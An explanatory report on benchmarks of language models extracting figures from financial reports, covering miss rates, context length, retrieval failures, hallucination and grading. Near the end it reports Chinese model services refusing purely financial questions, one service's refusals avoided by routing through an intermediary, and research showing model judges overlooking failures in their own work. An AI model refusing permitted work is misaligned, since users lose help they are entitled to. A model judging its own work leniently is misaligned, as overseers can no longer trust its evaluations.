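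Qwen3.8-27B had the highest miss rate, but this includes the 34% of groups for which it gave no usable answer, which the scoring counts as incomplete. In most of these cases, the model was still reasoning when it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. Without the two Qwen3.8 models, miss rates range from 26.6% to 38.5%.

The Qwen3.8 models' scores imply that they selected exactly the right set in between 85% and 90% of the groups they finished, compared with 71.8% for the best of the other six models. The groups they finished may have been easier. Still, both models reason before answering, whereas Qian and colleagues switched reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so those four might miss fewer figures with reasoning on.

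Errors in the answer key may explain some of the misses. Two accounting experts checked a tenth of the groups and corrected 2.1% of the labels on individual figures, affecting 15.4% of the groups checked. The corrections changed the models' average scores by no more than 1.4 points, but a single wrong label can make a complete set look incomplete.

### How misses add up

A high chance of finding each figure does not guarantee a complete set. Suppose a model finds each figure with a probability of 95%, and suppose its misses are independent, meaning that overlooking one figure does not make it more likely to overlook another. For a group of average size, the chance of finding every figure is

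0.95^7.8 ≈ 0.67

A third of such groups would be incomplete, which is close to the rate in the table. But this assumes that misses are independent, and the results contradict that. GPT-5.6 Luna found about 82% of the figures and completed 71% of the groups. If its misses were independent, it would have completed about 21% of groups of average size, and no more than 55% even if every group had only the minimum of three figures.

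The misses must therefore cluster, with the model finding every figure in most groups and overlooking several in the others. Skipping a whole column of comparatives would produce this pattern, although Qian and colleagues did not test for a cause. If a user notices that one figure is missing from an extracted table, others are probably missing too.

Larger groups were also more often incomplete. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed a figure in 27.7% of the groups with three to six figures and in 46.3% of those with seven or more.

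### How much the options help

The naming task is easier than it looks from its scores. A simple program without a language model got 70.2% right by picking the option that shared the most words with the English row labels. Qian and colleagues therefore made a harder version with twenty options, chosen because their wording resembled the row labels. The program's score fell to 36.3%, but the eight models still got between 89.4% and 97.5%, so they evidently do more than match words.

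Another task gave the model no concepts to choose from. It saw four excerpts with marked figures, three for one concept and one for a related concept, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing would score 25%. The eight models' scores ranged from 35.6% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 95.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 49.4%, even though it named 97.3% of concepts correctly when it had options.

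Some models may thus rely heavily on being given a list of names. However, the tasks are not directly comparable, because the odd excerpt often came from a concept more closely related to the original than the naming task allowed among its options. In practice, a user usually supplies the name of the line item, which is more like the selecting task. The spread matters more for someone who gives a model two companies' reports and asks which lines are comparable.

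In another task, the models had to identify which numbers were financial values and what kind each was. They almost always distinguished an amount on a date, such as inventory, from an amount over a period, such as revenue. Most did worse on prose than on tables, as the small models did in Nandula's test. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, scored 86.9 out of 100 on prose and 95.4 on tables.

### Greek reports and finance-trained models

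Seven of the eight models found a smaller share of the figures in Greek than in English or French. The gap between Greek and English was small for Claude Haiku 4.5, which found 77.1% of the Greek figures and 77.7% of the English ones, and larger for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which found 75.1% and 81.7%.

Language may not be the reason, because each company appears in only one language, and the Greek companies are generally smaller than the others and have different reports. All eight models also did slightly better in French than in English, which would be surprising if familiarity with the language decided the result. Naming hardly depended on English either, since accuracy changed by less than one point when Qian and colleagues removed the English excerpt.

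Extra training on financial material helped little. Qian and colleagues compared four small finance models with the general models they were built from. All four were 3.6 to 6.9 points worse at naming concepts, and they were also worse at finding the odd excerpt. In the selecting task, Fin-R1 gained 9.9 points on a score that combines precision and recall, ODA-Fin-RL-8B gained 0.6, and the other two scored lower. Fin-R1 still scored only 66.8, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size. Plutus-8B, a model for Greek finance, gave no usable answer to 71% of the selecting questions.

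The average prompt was about 1,200 tokens, roughly a hundredth of the length of an average annual report, and most of the concepts were common ones from the main financial statements. The test shows that models overlook figures even when a short prompt contains all of them, but it doesn't measure how many they would overlook in a whole report.

### Choosing among 17,688 concepts

A company that tags its accounts has far more than four options. FinTagging, the test by Wang and colleagues, uses the full list of 17,688 concepts for US accounting rules. It covers older models than MultiFinGround does, and the strongest are GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

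The model first finds the numbers that need a tag and sorts them into broad types, such as amounts of money or numbers of shares. DeepSeek-V3 did this best, with a recall of 84% and a precision of 59%. The model then links each number to its concept. The full list of concepts is too long to handle at once, so a search program shortlists 200 concepts whose descriptions resemble the text around the number, and the model chooses from those.

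In linking, DeepSeek-V3 chose the right concept for only 18.9% of the numbers and GPT-4o for 18.3%. Many of the errors came from the search, which put the right concept on the shortlist only about a third of the time. It did so for more than 65% of the numbers in sentences but for fewer than 30% of those in tables.

Better search alone would not have solved the problem. When Wang and colleagues supplied candidates that included the right concept, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose only to 21.4%. The numbers that the search program could not place seem to have been hard for the model too, possibly because the text supplied with each number averaged only about 60 tokens, which leaves little room for a table's title and headings.

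Three of the models got none right when they had to tag the numbers in a single step, without a shortlist. *XBRLTagRec* (2026) also uses a shortlist but builds it differently. A model trained for the purpose first writes a description of the number's likely concept, then a search program finds the ten closest official descriptions, and ChatGPT chooses among them by voting over several rounds.

In tagging, a model is given a number and must choose the best fit from thousands of narrow concepts. A user who asks for revenue has already named a familiar concept and needs only the number, so an accuracy of 18.9% in tagging does not mean that the model will fail such requests four times out of five. The low score matters more for rare items and for software that sorts every figure in a report into a database, where an agent may later pick a series with a similar name but a different meaning.

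*FinReporting* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) maps the accounts of US, Japanese and Chinese companies to only 18 common items. Lines that look alike may measure different things in different countries, and equivalent lines may have different labels. Fixed rules therefore extract and match the figures, and a language model only checks the result. The model can keep a value, correct it using evidence from the filing, or refer it to a person.

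With GPT-4o as the checker, accuracy was about 90% for US companies, 88% for Japanese ones and 82% for Chinese ones, whose reports are PDFs without tags. The system left more than a third of the Chinese fields empty. On the US filings, accuracy varied by only about 0.2 percentage points across six different models, so the matching must have depended mostly on the fixed rules and the tags.

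## Tests that give the model the whole report

When a model receives a whole annual report, the input is certain to include the page with the figure, as it is when someone supplies that page by hand. But the input also includes a hundred or more other pages, many of which may give the same line item for another year or segment. The model can therefore answer wrongly because it misreads the correct table or because it takes a figure from a different one.

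### Window size and usable length

A report fits in a model's context window if the report, the question and the answer together stay under the token limit. But a model that accepts 100,000 tokens may still be much worse at finding a figure among them than among 5,000.

An average report from LEDGER would barely fit in a context window of 131,072 tokens. A 200-page report with as many tokens per page would have about 183,000 tokens, so roughly the last 57 pages would not fit.

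When a report is too long for the model's context window, the software may refuse the request, split the report and put the question to each part, or cut off the excess. Vals AI uses the last method in one of the three tasks of its CorpFin test, where the software fills the window from the first page of the credit agreement and drops the rest. Kensho's *Long-Document QA* notes that many models with small windows cannot take in very long SEC filings, so they cannot answer questions about them on their own.

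Cutting from the end works badly for annual reports because the financial statements and notes come late. In a 10-K, the cut might remove the statements but leave the management commentary before them. A model could then still give a plausible revenue figure by using a rounded or adjusted number from the remaining text, and the user would have no obvious sign that the income statement was missing.

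Small context windows severely limited models in early tests. DocFinQA (2024) paired questions written for excerpts of about 700 words with the full filings, which averaged about 123,000 words. GPT-4 did far worse on the full filings than on the excerpts. Few models at the time could have read such a long filing in one go, so the result is a poor guide to current models.

### LEDGER's reports and answer key

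Moslonka and colleagues built LEDGER to test extraction from complete annual reports, including the glossy front sections that a 10-K leaves out. The reports cover the financial years 2009 to 2024, and the answer key has 118,048 values for 31 line items. These values come from XBRL tags for companies listed in the United States and from Yahoo Finance for others. Alpha Vantage, another data service, fills some of the remaining gaps. The average report has 23.6 known values because some items are unavailable for some companies and years.

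To save computing time, Moslonka and colleagues ran the models on only 494 of the 4,999 reports. These average about 83,000 tokens, a third less than the average for the whole collection, and they put the longest at about 115,000. All fit in the models' context window of 131,072 tokens, so the scores apply to reports that fit, and longer ones may give worse results.

### Errors from table conversion

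Moslonka and colleagues also checked how well their software had converted the tables to text. Fifteen people compared about 1,150 converted tables with images of the original pages and judged 81.5% of the tables correctly aligned. Of these tables, 273 had three graders each, and all three agreed 87.2% of the time.

The conversion rarely got digits wrong. The usual problem was the layout of complex tables, where a genuine number can end up in the wrong row or column without looking odd.

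Although nearly one table in five failed the audit, the best model found more than 90% of single figures. This may be because a table fails even if only some of its cells are out of place, a common figure often appears on several pages, and the main statements probably have simpler layouts than the notes. Moslonka and colleagues did not trace the models' errors to faulty tables, so the share of errors caused by conversion is unknown. It is safer to check a figure from a complicated note against the original page, because the converted text may contain the same mistake as the answer.

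### One figure at a time

In LEDGER's first extraction task, the model receives a report and a chatbot-style question about one line item. It returns the value, its scale and the page number, or states that it did not find the figure. The 10,000 questions vary in wording and sometimes use an alternative name for the company. All of them are about values that a search had already located on a relevant page of the report. An answer counts as correct if it is within 0.05% of the value in the answer key.

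Moslonka and colleagues tested four open models. Recall was 91.4% for Qwen3.6-27B, 87.9% for Ministral-3-14B and 85.3% for gpt-oss-20b, but only 15.0% for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. Qwen3.6-27B's precision was 93.5%. Qwen3.6-27B ran with reasoning switched off and gpt-oss-20b ran at low reasoning effort. More reasoning might have raised both models' scores, as it did for most of the small models in Nandula's test. Restated figures and vendor errors in the answer key may also have lowered the scores slightly.

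gpt-oss-20b did better here than in Nandula's test, even though that test gave it only three pages; it scored 74.4% there at low effort. The choice of figures probably explains the difference. LEDGER covers only common items for the whole group, mostly found in the main statements. Nandula's test also includes segments, earlier periods and numbers in prose, and requires a matching quote. So for small models, the kind of figure can matter more than the length of the report.

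### All 31 figures at once

In LEDGER's second extraction task, the model must return all 31 items in a single answer. The software enforces a fixed format by blocking any token that would break it. The scoring covers the 13,519 values in the answer key for the 494 reports, about 27 per report.

Recall and precision together show how many figures each model got right, got wrong or left blank. The table gives these shares in percent.

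| Model | One figure: right | wrong | blank | All figures: right | wrong | blank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.4 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 77.2 | 12.9 | 9.9 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 87.9 | 11.3 | 0.8 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 5.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.3 | 13.0 | 1.7 | 65.7 | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 15.0 | 83.0 | 2.0 | 65.5 | 18.5 | 16.0 |

At these rates, Qwen3.6-27B would get about 21 of a report's 27 values right when asked for all of them at once, get three or four wrong, and leave the rest blank. If it were as accurate as when asked for one value at a time, it would get about 25 right and two wrong.

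That comparison probably exaggerates how much worse models do when asked for everything. The single questions covered only values that had already been located in the report. The full set was not filtered this way, so it may include revised amounts that the report does not contain and no model could extract.

The answer key can't explain Ministral's sharp drop in accuracy. Qwen3.6-27B got 77.2% of the same values right, so at least that share could be extracted, and the two models were only 3.5 points apart when asked for single figures. Ministral filled in 95% of the values and got more than half of them wrong. Moslonka and colleagues describe many of these as hallucinated. A form with a space for every item may encourage some models to fill them all. A model that answers single questions well may still be a poor choice for filling a spreadsheet.

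Nemotron's score instead rose from 15.0% to 65.5%. In the single-figure task, it consistently got the scale wrong, which made most of its answers useless even when it had found the right number. Moslonka and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fixed format, which suppressed the scaling error. The first score therefore understated Nemotron's ability to find figures. Users can catch a consistent error like this by first asking for a few figures they already know.

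The two tasks differ in output format as well as in the number of figures, and Nemotron's result shows that format alone can matter a lot. A cleaner experiment would keep the format fixed and ask for one, five, ten and then all 31 items.

Even when each figure is requested in a separate question, the software can process the report just once, store the intermediate results and reuse them for every question. This technique, called prefix caching, cut the work of processing the input by a factor of about 21 in Moslonka's tests.

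### Tables of calculated figures

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, compare how stronger models handle single values and tables. Their test, FinIndices, uses the financial statements of 829 listed Chinese companies. The inputs average about 16,000 tokens and reach at most about 32,000, a quarter of the length of an average annual report. They include the statements, often for several periods, but not the commentary or notes.

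The answers are indicators such as return on assets or growth in net assets, so the model has to extract several figures and then calculate with them. A wrong answer therefore does not show which step failed. The test has two versions, only one of which includes the formula in the question. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Formula given: one value | table | No formula: one value | table |
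|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6 | 70.7 | 64.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.5 | 72.8 | 58.2 | 34.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 38.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3 | 66.9 | 60.9 | 34.2 |

All four models score lower on tables, but the scoring is much stricter there. A table has 7.75 values on average, and one wrong value makes the whole table count as wrong. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had got each value right with a probability of 79.6%, independently of the others, it would have completed only this share of average-sized tables:

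0.796^7.75 ≈ 0.17

It actually completed 70.7%. Its errors may cluster in a few tables, or the indicators in the tables may be easier. Either way, the lower table scores do not show that a model is more likely to get a given value wrong when it has to produce several.

Tong and colleagues also describe two cases in which Gemini calculated a single indicator correctly but got the same type of indicator wrong in a table. In the first, the growth in net assets over a year had to be calculated from the balance on the same date a year earlier, which was in another report. Gemini used the balance from the beginning of the reporting period, which was next to the current one on the company's balance sheet, and answered −3.25% instead of −4.22%. In the second, it left out some losses that belonged in the calculation and gave a ratio of 129.82% instead of 94.06%.

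Tong and colleagues conclude that producing a table uses up capacity that the model needs for reasoning. The cases are weak evidence for this because the single question and the table were about different companies, and the company in the table may have had more awkward accounts. Gemini also got the other six of the eight values in the two comparisons right. Asking for the same indicator of the same company, once as a single question and once in a table, would be a fairer test.

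The effect of the formula is clearer. Without it, Gemini's accuracy on tables fell from 70.7% to 38.2%, and the other three models lost similar amounts. Someone who wants a ratio from an annual report should therefore give the model the formula, or ask only for the underlying figures and calculate the ratio in a spreadsheet.

### The effect of length

A controlled test of the effect of length has to keep the question the same and change only the amount of text around the answer. Comparing short documents with long ones is a poor way to measure this effect, because the documents differ in other ways too. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), models scored about 60% at detecting errors in short industry research reports and under 10% in bond prospectuses, but a prospectus is also a different kind of document. *FinDocMRE* (2026) found that scores on questions about financial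 documents did not fall steadily as page count rose, partly because the longest documents were mostly official reports with a professional layout.

In *Document Haystack*, Huybrechts, Ronanki and colleagues (2025) tested models on 25 10-K filings, each more than 200 pages long. They cut every filing to eight lengths, from 5 to 200 pages, and planted sentences such as "The secret sport is basketball" throughout. The models received the filing as either extracted text or page images and had to answer questions like "What is the secret sport in the document?" The table shows accuracy in percent for the two models that could process all the lengths in both forms.

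| Pages | Nova Lite: text | images | Gemini 2.0 Flash: text | images |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 83.2 |
| 25 | 98.9 | 85.0 | 99.5 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 93.9 | 69.6 | 97.1 | 58.4 |
| 200 | 89.9 | 62.9 | 91.8 | 51.8 |

The models scored 7 to 10 points lower on 200 pages of text than on 5, and more than 30 points lower when the pages were images. Both models are small and from an earlier generation, so current ones may do better. But the task is easier than finding revenue, because nothing else in a 10-K resembles a sentence about a secret sport. In a real report, every extra page may add another figure with the same label.

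Liu and Liu (2026) used more realistic facts in *Reading Is Not Using*. For each of 12 US companies, they wrote a paragraph with specific amounts, such as a legal settlement or the limit in a loan agreement, and inserted it into a condensed version of the company's annual report. They then added unrelated accounting and legal text until the input reached 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, and asked the model what the filing disclosed about the subject of the inserted paragraph.

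Most models did well. Qwen3.5-9B passed for all 12 companies at every length. Qwen3.8-Max, a larger commercial model, scored 0.77 for answer completeness at 2,000 tokens and 0.74 at 128,000. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model running at its lowest reasoning setting, whose passes fell from 12 companies to 7 at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Liu and Liu also asked about companies' own disclosures in 20 complete 10-K filings, and the largest open model in the study answered correctly for all 20.

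With only 12 companies, the experiment could easily miss a drop of a few points. The added text was also unrelated to the company, so it contained no earlier-year or segment figures that a model might confuse with the right one. Still, the results suggest that length alone does little to stop a capable model from finding a distinctive amount.

The same study also tested investment advice. At 2,000 tokens, the inserted risk raised the probability that Qwen3.5-9B would recommend selling the shares by 3.2 percentage points. From 32,000 tokens on, it had no more effect than an irrelevant paragraph, although the model could still state the amounts when asked. A model that can report a figure correctly may therefore still fail to use it in a broader judgement. Extracting the key facts first and placing them in a structured summary just before the final question restored the risk's effect, even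 at 128,000 tokens.

### Many figures from complete filings

Longer input reduces accuracy more when a task requires many figures. *DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on drawing charts from data in 10-K filings, and scored the extracted numbers separately from the calculations and the drawing. The models received either only the tables with the required figures, the same tables with 20 rows of text above and below each, or the complete filings, sometimes several for one chart.

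The extraction score combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight models averaged 0.385 when given only the tables and 0.366 when also given the nearby text, but complete filings cut the average by more than half, to 0.167. Even with tables alone, the best model scored only 0.498. The charts often need many values, so these scores are not the probability of finding a single figure.

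The averages hide large differences:

| Model | Tables only | Complete filings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.498 | 0.442 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.485 | 0.420 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.408 | 0.183 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.401 | 0.173 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.431 | 0.046 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.374 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.274 | 0.017 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.211 | 0.024 |

Tang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some filings may have been too long for the model's context window, so the software cut off tables the model needed, or the irrelevant text may have made the right tables harder to find. They did not test which explanation was right. The two Gemini models lost the least, and their windows of a million tokens are larger than those of the other six, which suggests that the cut tables were the problem. LEDGER's results also suggest this, because open models much smaller than the four in this table found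 most single figures in reports that fit in their windows.

The run with complete filings used a sample of 50 tasks because of its cost, so small differences between models mean little. But the drops for the six models outside the Gemini family are too large for the small sample to explain.

### The position of the figure

General research has found that language models answer less accurately when the relevant passage is in the middle of a long input than when it is near the beginning or end. So a note on page 80 of an annual report might be harder for a model to find than a highlights table on page 2.

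Liu and Liu varied the position of a paragraph inserted in financial filings, but they measured its effect on the investment recommendation, not on lookup. For these recommendations, the total length of the input mattered more than the paragraph's distance from the question. In an input of 8,000 tokens, moving the paragraph from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the question did not measurably change its influence. Lengthening the input to 32,000 tokens reduced its influence, even though the paragraph stayed 1,000 tokens from the question. In still longer inputs, moving the paragraph closer to the question did not increase its influence.

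Looking up figures may work differently, since Qwen3.5-9B could state the amounts at lengths where they no longer affected its recommendation. The position of a figure is also hard to separate from its type in ordinary reports, because highlights come first and detailed notes last. A model may do worse on later pages because the tables there are more complicated.

### Models with windows of a million tokens

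A single report will rarely need to be cut to fit a context window of a million tokens. In *VELC-Bench*, Dilmegani tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on inputs of a million tokens and Claude Fable 5 on inputs of 850,000. The benchmark has models find a metric and check a claimed value against it, which differs from extraction because the claim already gives the model a number to look for.

Lee and Hong (2026) tested whether strong models answer more accurately when long inputs are split in two, in *Hierarchical Reranking for Scalable Financial RAG System*. Their software gave the model 20 retrieved passages for each financial question. If the input exceeded 64,000 tokens, the software split the passages into two groups, got the model's answer from each and combined the answers. Splitting raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 81.0% to 81.5% and changed the accuracy of GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and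 Gemini 3 Pro by less than 0.4 percentage points.

Lee and Hong chose the threshold because they had seen a noticeable decline beyond 64,000 tokens, but the small gains from splitting show little sign of that decline. However, if only a few inputs were that long, even a large improvement on them would barely raise the average.

Results are worse on harder questions. In *FinSAgent* (2026), a long-context model given complete 10-Ks answered 64 of 143 FinanceBench questions fully correctly. FinanceBench also tests reasoning, so this result is a poor estimate of how often such a model would return the wrong revenue figure.

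Qwen3.6-27B's recall of 91.4% on common items in a report that fits in the context window is probably a cautious estimate of what the strongest models can do, since it is a fairly small model and ran without reasoning. Its 77.2% on a full set of 31 items is a less certain guide, because Ministral's results show that skill with single figures may not carry over to a full set, and LEDGER's published scores do not include a frontier model. Moslonka and colleagues have released the reports, answer keys and scoring software, so developers of frontier models, or their customers, could run the same test.

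## A test with one retrieval pipeline and twenty models

Financial Touchstone, a test by Spörer, measures how often a retrieval pipeline misses the passage that holds the figure. All the models answer the same questions from the same retrieved passages, so retrieval cannot explain why one model scores higher than another.

### Reports, questions and passages

The version of August 2026 has 495 annual reports, all in English, from companies in 22 countries. Most cover the years 2021 to 2023. There are 2,967 questions, six for almost every report, and they ask for:

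- total revenue;
- the growth rate of revenue over the year;
- the cash flows from operating, investing and financing activities;
- the key financial metrics, such as net income, earnings per share and profit margins;
- the business segments and their details;
- the legal form of the company, such as Inc. or AG.

Spörer based these types on earlier research into what stock analysts ask most often. Each question also names the company and the year.

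The reports contain about 83 million tokens altogether, so the average length is

83,000,000 ÷ 495 ≈ 168,000 tokens

The five chunks of 1,000 tokens that the models receive are about 3% of that.

Five chunks are enough for a legal form or a revenue figure that the company states clearly. Cash flows and key metrics are harder to cover because they are often spread over several pages. Spörer's human annotators had the same problem when they searched the PDFs by keyword, sometimes finding half of a table but missing its header or a footnote on the page before.

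### Scores when the search succeeded

The language model used as the judge also classified whether the five chunks contained enough information for a full answer. For 575 questions, or 19%, they did not. Spörer excludes these questions from the models' headline scores, which cover the other 2,392.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate on those questions, at 88.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 86.7%. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came third with 83.5%. None of the twenty models is among the strongest of late 2026.

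Spörer compares these scores with a human baseline of 82.8%, which only the top three models exceed. But the people had to find the information themselves, and a figure they overlooked counted against them, while the models' scores exclude questions for which the search failed to find the information. A fair comparison has to include those questions in the models' scores.

### Accuracy with the failed searches included

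Across all twenty models, accuracy was 77.9% when the chunks were sufficient and 12.0% when they were not. Weighting the two rates by the number of questions gives the accuracy of the whole process:

(2,392 × 0.779 + 575 × 0.120) ÷ 2,967 ≈ 0.65

Spörer's count of failures confirms this. Twenty models each answered 2,967 questions, and 20,682 of the 59,340 answers (34.9%) failed, leaving 65.1% correct.

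The 12.0% is above zero because the judge called the chunks insufficient whenever they lacked part of the full answer. Those chunks might still contain the main figure, which was sometimes enough for the answer to pass.

The two Claude models got 12% to 13% of the 575 questions right, so Claude Opus 4.6 answered about 74% of all the questions correctly. Kimi K2.6 was one of four models that scored between 20% and 29% on the 575, which puts it between 71% and 73% overall. The gap between Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 therefore shrinks from five points to between one and three.

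On this basis, people beat the best model by about nine points. The size of that lead is uncertain because Spörer measured the human baseline for the 2025 version of the test and has since revised all six questions and tightened the grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.6% on the 2025 version, according to the University of St. Gallen's *New Benchmark shows* (2025), but 76.6% on the 2026 version. People might also have scored differently on the revised test.

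Spörer had two annotators independently answer 46 questions. He considers the results consistent with the old baseline, but 46 questions are too few to reveal a change of several points. The annotators worked without time pressure and were told to check every answer twice. Spörer therefore regards 82.8% as an upper limit for people doing similar work in a company.

### Retrieval's share of the failures

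Spörer attributes 48.9% of all failures to retrieval. This share follows from the same numbers. The 575 questions with insufficient chunks produced 11,500 answers from the twenty models, and 88% of these, or 10,120, were wrong:

10,120 ÷ 20,682 ≈ 0.489

A fifth of the questions thus account for almost half of the failures.

In the 2025 version, which tested eleven models on 2,878 questions about 480 reports, the University of St. Gallen attributed two-thirds of the errors to retrieval. Spörer attributes the lower share in 2026 to the larger group of models, which includes more with weak comprehension that add errors of their own. Stricter grading probably contributed too, since an incomplete answer that once passed may now count as the model's error. The lower share doesn't show that the search improved.

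The share also varies by model. Claude Opus 4.6 made about 280 errors on questions with sufficient chunks and about 500 on the others, so retrieval accounts for about 64% of its failures. A better model makes fewer errors when the chunks are sufficient, so retrieval's share rises even if the search stays the same.

Spörer concludes that companies have more to gain from improving the search than from switching models. If every search succeeded and the average model kept its accuracy of 77.9%, it would gain 13 points. Replacing it with Claude Opus 4.6 would gain only nine. But the share of failed searches would have to fall from 19% to about 6% before the average model overtook Claude Opus 4.6 with the existing pipeline. The calculation also assumes that the 575 questions are no harder to answer than the rest once the model has the right text. They may well be harder, since information scattered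 over several pages is difficult to find and to put together.

### Accurate models and models that rarely hallucinate

The most accurate models do not always hallucinate least. The table gives accuracy and hallucination rates in percent, excluding failed searches.

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.5 | 0.13 |
| Human annotators | 82.8 | 2.8 |
| Mistral 3 | 81.3 | 13.0 |
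| Grok 4.1 | 80.9 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.6 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4 | 71.3 | 4.2 |
| Magistral | 70.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2 | 4.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest hallucination rate of the twenty models but is only thirteenth in accuracy. Mistral 3 is fifth in accuracy and has the highest hallucination rate.

This can happen because omissions and misread figures make an answer wrong but aren't hallucinations. A model might also give every requested figure correctly but add a profit forecast that isn't in the text.

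Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy implies about 560 wrong or incomplete answers to the 2,392 questions, but its hallucination rate of 0.08% amounts to only two answers. Nearly all its errors must therefore be omissions or real figures that it misread. As in Nandula's test, checking that a number appears in the source would not catch the misread figures. The check would be much more useful for Mistral 3's answers with unsupported content, which number about 310 at its hallucination rate.

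The difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 is a single answer, two against three. With the failed searches included, Kimi K2.6 has the lower rate, 0.13% against 0.17%. The judge also accepted only the retrieved chunks as a source, so it would count a true figure that a model remembered from training as a hallucination.

### Unilever's segments

Only two of the twenty models, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-Max, passed the question about Unilever's business segments in 2021. The answer key lists five areas: hygiene, skin care, prestige beauty, functional nutrition and plant-based foods. The retrieved chunks also listed three divisions: Beauty & Personal Care, Foods & Refreshment and Home Care. Spörer concludes that models have trouble when a company divides its business in more than one way.

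The answer key is doubtful here. Unilever's *Annual Report and Accounts 2021* gives the turnover of the three divisions as €21.9 billion, €20.0 billion and €10.6 billion, which add up to the group's €52.4 billion apart from rounding. It mentions prestige beauty and functional nutrition as fast-growing businesses that the company was building through acquisitions. Unilever reported by the three divisions until it reorganised in 2022. Spörer also describes the three divisions as the formal reporting segments and the five areas as strategic growth spaces.

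In accounting, a "segment" is normally a part of the business for which a company reports results. A model that named the three divisions would have given the answer most accountants expect, but the judge would have marked it wrong. Someone who wants segment revenue can avoid this ambiguity by asking for the "reportable segments" in the notes to the accounts.

Still, the difficulty is real, since Spörer found that segment questions were the hardest for the human annotators too.

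### Bajaj Finance's growth rate

Two models correctly gave the revenue growth of Bajaj Finance, an Indian lender, from its 2023 report. Six others, including both Claude models, Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.2, hallucinated plausible growth rates that the retrieved text did not support. Spörer blames the format of the report, which spreads the data over several tables with different financial-year conventions.

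A growth rate is riskier to extract than revenue because it depends on two figures, which must have the same definition and scope. The revenue of the invented Norbeck Tools grew by 9.5%. If a model mistakenly took "total revenue and other income" for 2025 and plain revenue for 2024, it would get

4,871 ÷ 4,395 − 1 ≈ 10.8%

Both inputs are in the table, but 10.8% is not, and no valid calculation produces it. A judge could reasonably call it a hallucination even though the model only misread a row. Some of the six answers about Bajaj Finance may have arisen this way, though Spörer does not trace how the models produced them. Asking for the two revenue figures along with the growth rate would make such a mistake much easier to spot.

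### Tata Consultancy Services' revenue in crores

The question about the 2022 revenue of Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, required only one figure. Twelve models got it right, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did not.

The table was in crores. One crore is ten million, so an entry of 50,000 crore rupees means

50,000 × 10,000,000 = 500,000,000,000 rupees

or 500 billion. If a model took the crores for millions, it would report 50 billion, which is ten times too small. Such an error is harder to notice than the errors in the Swiss test, where most of the wrongly scaled amounts were a thousand times too small. Indian reports may also group digits differently and print 150,000 as 1,50,000.

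GLM 5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, all from Chinese companies, answered correctly. Spörer suggests that Chinese models may have seen more Asian financial documents in training. One question is weak evidence for that, and the overall results count against it, since the models ranked much the same on US reports as on the rest. A user can ask the model to state the unit exactly as it appears in the report and do the conversion separately.

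### Differences between countries

All the models did slightly better on US reports than on others. Spörer infers that US reports are easier, which is plausible because the SEC prescribes the order of topics in a 10-K. Indian reports had the highest hallucination rates. Every report was in English, so the test did not measure how well the models handle reports in Chinese, Japanese or German.

The models mostly seem not to have memorised US companies' accounts, which might also have helped them with those companies. Their accuracy was low on questions with insufficient chunks, although a model that knew the answers would not have needed the text. They also did no better on older reports, which have had more time to enter training data. Average accuracy was 76.8% for 2021, 77.4% for 2022 and 81.0% for 2023.

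Memorisation is harder to rule out for the newest models. *FinancialTouchstone Dataset* (2025) made the earlier version available for download, including the answers, in November 2025. Kimi K2.6, GLM-4.7, Qwen3-Max and ERNIE 5.1 have the latest training data, and they are the four models that scored 20% to 29% when the chunks were insufficient. They may instead be better at using incomplete information, or the different judge used to score them may have been more lenient.

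A few answers failed for political reasons. Models from Chinese companies refused 18 purely financial questions out of 23,736 attempts. Fifteen of the refusals concerned the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Three versions of DeepSeek each refused the same five questions about the company. The refusals may come from a filter in the service rather than from the model. Moonshot AI's service refused 20 questions put to Kimi K2.6, six of them about Nintendo, but the model answered all 20 when Spörer sent them through an intermediary.

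### How reliable the grades are

Claude Opus 4.6 graded sixteen of the models, including itself. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, graded the other four with the same instructions. Other models regraded a sample of 100 answers and agreed with 89% to 94% of the original verdicts. If spread evenly, the sample included only about five answers per model, too few to show whether Claude Opus 4.6 favoured its own answers.

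Models can favour their own work when they act as judges. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models judge their own and one another's work by criteria that a program could also check. On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.78 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own work as in that of unrelated models. It showed no such bias on instruction-following tasks.

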